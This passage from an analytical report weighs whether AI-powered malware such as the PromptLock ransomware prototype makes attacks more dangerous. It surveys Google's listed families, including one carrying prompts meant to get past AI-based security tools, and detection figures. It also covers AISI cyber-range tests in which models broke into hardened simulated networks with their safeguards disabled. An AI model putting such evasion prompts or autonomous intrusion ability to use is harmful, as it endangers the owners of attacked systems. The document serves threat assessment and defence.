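The claim is wrong if "first" means the earliest example now known, unless MalTerminal, which came before PromptLock, counts only as a tool for making ransomware. It is also wrong if "AI-powered ransomware" means an attack on a real victim, because PromptLock had none. JadePuffer has a better claim to being the first AI-operated attack that encrypted a real victim's data, although a human chose the target. ESET could have avoided most of the dispute by describing PromptLock as the first known prototype of ransomware that calls a model.

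## Whether PromptLock showed that AI makes malware more dangerous

PromptLock could be the first AI-powered ransomware without being more dangerous than earlier ransomware. Uplift is the extra harm an attacker can do with AI compared with the tools already available. AI could provide it by making new kinds of attack possible, letting less skilled people carry out familiar ones, or making familiar attacks faster or more numerous. Much of the disagreement over PromptLock arose because people had different kinds of uplift in mind.

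In the NYU study, Raz and colleagues tested whether their program could complete each stage of an attack. They didn't measure uplift, meaning whether a criminal would do more damage with the program than with ransomware already on sale. They did argue that cheap runs would make small victims worth attacking, which would be uplift through more attacks. But ordinary ransomware also costs almost nothing to run again once someone has written it, so any saving would have to come from automating work that a person now does by hand, such as reading stolen files and tailoring the demand to them.

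### Google's five families

Google Threat Intelligence Group mentioned PromptLock in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a survey of how hackers were using AI, published on 5 November 2025. Google's analysts announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". They wrote that attackers had previously used AI to work faster but were now deploying malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. They listed five families of malware with "novel AI capabilities".

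| Family | What it does | Part played by AI | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitShell | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Carries prompts meant to get past AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
| PromptFlux | Installs a decoy program and tries to spread | Asks Google's Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Steals and encrypts files | Has a model write its scripts | Experimental |
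| PromptSteal (LameHug) | Steals documents | Has a model write its commands | Observed in operations |
| QuietVault | Steals software developers' access keys | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to find more secrets | Observed in operations |

PromptSteal is the best evidence for the "new operational phase", because Russian military hackers used it against Ukraine. But in the two prompts Google published, PromptSteal requests only commands that collect details about the computer and copy office documents into a folder. A competent programmer could write those commands in minutes, so the case shows that hackers used AI in a real operation but gained little capability from it. FruitShell, as Google describes it, doesn't call a model.

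The two programs that used AI most ambitiously, PromptLock and PromptFlux, were the two that Google marked experimental. No attacker had made PromptLock. PromptFlux's developers had disabled its self-rewriting function in the code, and Google judged that the program couldn't compromise a device in its current state.

Dan Goodin of the technology site Ars Technica concluded that same month that the five samples were easy to detect, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont saw no credible threat in them. The Cyber Express' *AI Malware Detected in the Wild as Threats Evolve* also described the malware as often lacking in functionality. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, conceded to O’Flaherty (2025) in *AI Autopsy* that most of it was experimental, but said it was "a step forward from hypothetical" and would soon be practical.

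Hultquist's forecast is compatible with what Goodin and Beaumont said about the samples. The phrase "operational phase" is harder to reconcile with their comments, because it describes the present and PromptLock was not in operation.

The university took Google's report as vindication. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* said the findings "confirm that attackers are now creating similar malware". PromptSteal is similar in that a model writes its commands. However, Google saw it in June 2025, before the NYU team started work in late July, so it does not show that attackers were copying the team. PromptSteal also did not attempt a whole extortion attack without an operator, which was what made the NYU prototype unusual.

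David Sancho, a researcher at Trend Micro, told O'Flaherty that such malware is limited in practice because it stops working when the model's provider cuts off access, as Google had done by disabling the keys that PromptFlux used. A request to Gemini would also stand out on a network where nobody uses Gemini. But Sancho wrongly described all the samples as calling Gemini. PromptLock uses an open-weight model, which has no key for a provider to disable.

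### What the antivirus figures mean

Raz told CyberScoop in September 2025 that the uploaded file had evaded all the major antivirus vendors. Two months later, Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4, a security training company, told O'Flaherty that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal flagged PromptLock. Both statements can be true, because Raz was describing the upload in August and Kraemer the situation in November. In between, ESET had published digital fingerprints of the samples and the name its own products gave them, so any other vendor could block those exact files.

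Neither figure establishes how dangerous the technique is. It is common for no scanner to recognise a new file, and Raz said the team hadn't crafted the code to stand out. Kraemer called PromptLock "easily detected", but his figure is also consistent with nearly two-thirds of the scanners missing a sample that had been well known for months. VirusTotal's scanners mostly judge a file by its contents, while a security product on a working computer can also monitor what the program does.

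Researchers at the software company Splunk looked at the program's activity instead. *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* describes how they ran it in a laboratory and used the logs to write rules for detecting similar programs. Some of the rules rely on records kept by Ollama, which a victim would have only if the attacker ran the model on the victim's own Ollama server.

### An old trick and an established defence

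Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017 and is now a researcher at the security company Expel, has made the most detailed case against the alarm about AI malware. He set out much of it in an interview on 14 April 2026, which Expel published as *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), and extended it that September in *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay on his own site, MalwareTech.

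He began with polymorphic malware, which changes its code between copies or runs and is decades older than LLMs. He said antivirus companies responded by moving to behavioural detection, which examines what a program does rather than what its code looks like. Criminals can already buy tools that rewrite malware well, so he saw no reason for them to adopt "a worse version of an existing technology just because it uses AI".

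This is a good answer to the claim that PromptLock is dangerous because its scripts differ each time. Raz also told CyberScoop that the running times and telemetry would vary, which would make separate attacks harder to connect. That could be a problem for investigators, but the program still has to open a victim's files, copy them out and encrypt them, and behavioural detection looks for those actions. The NYU team's evidence that it might escape notice came from a run that encrypted only nine files.

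Hutchins overstated how far detection solves the problem, as his later essay shows. In September he wrote that ransomware still succeeds on networks with good detection software, most often because the software raises an alert and the organisation reacts too slowly. According to figures he cited from the security company CrowdStrike, attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first compromised machine to another machine or a more powerful account. Detection is therefore not enough if the organisation takes days to contain the attack, and an attacker who became faster with AI's help would benefit from that delay without having to evade anything.

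CrowdStrike presented the falling times partly as an effect of AI. Hutchins replied that the times had been falling steadily since 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that the usual route through a company's network is simple enough to automate with an ordinary script. He also pointed out that models are slower than conventional code, and wrote that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. This difference in speed matters less for the stage of a ransomware attack that people still mostly carry out by hand, because a model would only have to be faster than a person.

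### Whether criminals need AI, and how much skill it replaces

In the September essay, Hutchins argued that most criminals take the easiest route, which is to buy a service. Malware, phishing, code-rewriting and access to company networks are for sale, and he considered nearly all of these services cheaper and more effective than anything a criminal could build and maintain with AI.

However, criminals can also buy AI tools. O'Flaherty quoted Billy Leonard, technical lead of Google's threat group, as saying in November 2025 that safeguards on mainstream models had driven many criminals to unrestricted models on underground markets. He thought these gave less skilled people "a significant advantage" and would make it easier for many to get into cybercrime. Google Threat Intelligence Group found sellers offering subscription tiers, much as legitimate software companies do, and advertising nearly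 every notable product as able to help with phishing.

Advertisements are weak evidence that a product works. Hutchins compared using WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal models, to painting a house with a toothbrush. A stronger example is the ransomware that Anthropic found on sale in 2025, which its seller apparently couldn't have built without Claude. Its buyers got their malware ready-made, as Hutchins expects criminals to do, but it had still been built with AI.

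That seller is also a counterexample to Hutchins's view of unskilled attackers. Hutchins, an experienced malware developer, had tested models himself, once using his own expertise and once playing someone with no knowledge. He told Scholes that a novice tends to get malware that doesn't work. A moderately skilled attacker gets working malware, he said, but models tend to use the most common methods, which security products recognise best. An expert works somewhat faster with a model. Hutchins didn't say how many attempts he made or which models he used, so his results are hard to compare with anyone else's, and models have improved since.

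Expel's other evidence has a similar limit. Expel analyst Aaron Walton said he recognises AI-written malware by the emojis in its comments, and Hutchins had traced one state-backed group's code to a particular model in the same way. This method finds only malware whose authors were careless enough to leave such comments in, so it can't show that AI-written malware in general is crude.

Steve Povolny, a research director at the security company Exabeam, told SecurityWeek in September 2025 that attack methods hadn't changed much, but that everything was "a whole lot easier, faster and cheaper for attackers". He compared them to people who can't program but now create business software. Expel summarised the Hutchins interview as saying that AI had produced "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more people could carry out attacks but the best attacks were no better. Povolny and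 the sceptics agree that AI makes attackers somewhat more capable and faster, but disagree about how much this matters. PromptLock doesn't help settle that disagreement, because skilled researchers built it and no criminal used it.

### Whether models can plan an attack

Hutchins's boldest claim, made in the April interview, was that LLMs "can't truly think or reason" and that their simulated reasoning "caps out at a certain level". An attack that ran from start to finish without human direction would therefore need people to build much of the software around the model. PromptLock fits that description well, because its authors laid out the steps in advance.

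If a model can work out how to break into a network, whether it truly reasons makes no difference to the victim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, against a deliberately vulnerable network with no active defenders. In MalwareTech, Hutchins put the cost at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success and argued that a criminal could hire several people for that amount.

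Those objections were reasonable for that test, but newer results have made them outdated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the models began with a connection to the network but no login details for its Windows systems. They had to obtain a form of the administrator's password from the research department's systems without being told how. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, about a fiftieth of Hutchins's lower figure for the easier range.

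This refutes the practical part of what Hutchins said in April. For security purposes, a model that investigates an unfamiliar network and works out a way through it is planning. That is also far more than PromptLock's model had to do.

Zorz lists several limits on the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's router let the models reach internal systems more easily than intended. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects passwords from intruders, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Credential Guard is one of the main protections Hutchins recommends in his September essay, so the test doesn't refute his advice to defenders. AISI also didn't directly measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

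The disabled safeguards matter less if criminals can get equally capable models that have none. PromptLock's open-weight model could not match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the best models in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months. During 2026 AISI found that they had narrowed the gap, but cautioned that they might not repeat the latest jumps in ability. The best models were also improving faster than AISI had expected. It measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved on even the faster trend.

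### How common AI attacks are

In September 2026, Hutchins used PromptLock as an example of how the news distorts readers' view of AI attacks. Technology sites and security vendors were "buzzing for weeks", he wrote in MalwareTech, about a university project that nobody had deployed in a real attack. Readers come to think AI attacks are common because every one makes headlines, while successful phishing emails don't. Meet Udeshi of the NYU team had described the project as a warning. A warning can be worth publishing before any attack takes place, but the coverage it receives doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

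Sceptics gained another reason for distrust in the autumn of 2025. Researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and executives at the security company Safe Security had written a working paper on about 2,800 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported their finding that 80.83% of attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence". Beaumont dismissed the paper as almost complete nonsense. Hutchins ridiculed its methods, saying that the researchers counted an attack as AI-powered if the group behind it was known to use AI for anything at all, and that they never explained how they knew. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, which removed a badly founded estimate but did not provide a better one.

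Hutchins still considered AI-automated attacks "extremely rare" in September 2026, and British officials' observations that autumn gave him some support. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described much the same position on 3 November. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expected attacks to rise because attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, and "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

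Horne predicted that AI would increase the speed and volume of attacks, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) emphasised the same effects. The agency's tone became more urgent in December, after AISI's results. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in the leading models changed their "risk calculus".

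The number of known cases may also understate how often attackers use AI. Bitdefender could only infer AI's role in the 3AM school attack, largely from the pauses between commands. Few victims are likely to have such detailed records or an investigator who thinks to check them. However, a rise in total attacks would be easier to notice, and as of early November officials hadn't seen attacks increase in step with the models' capabilities.
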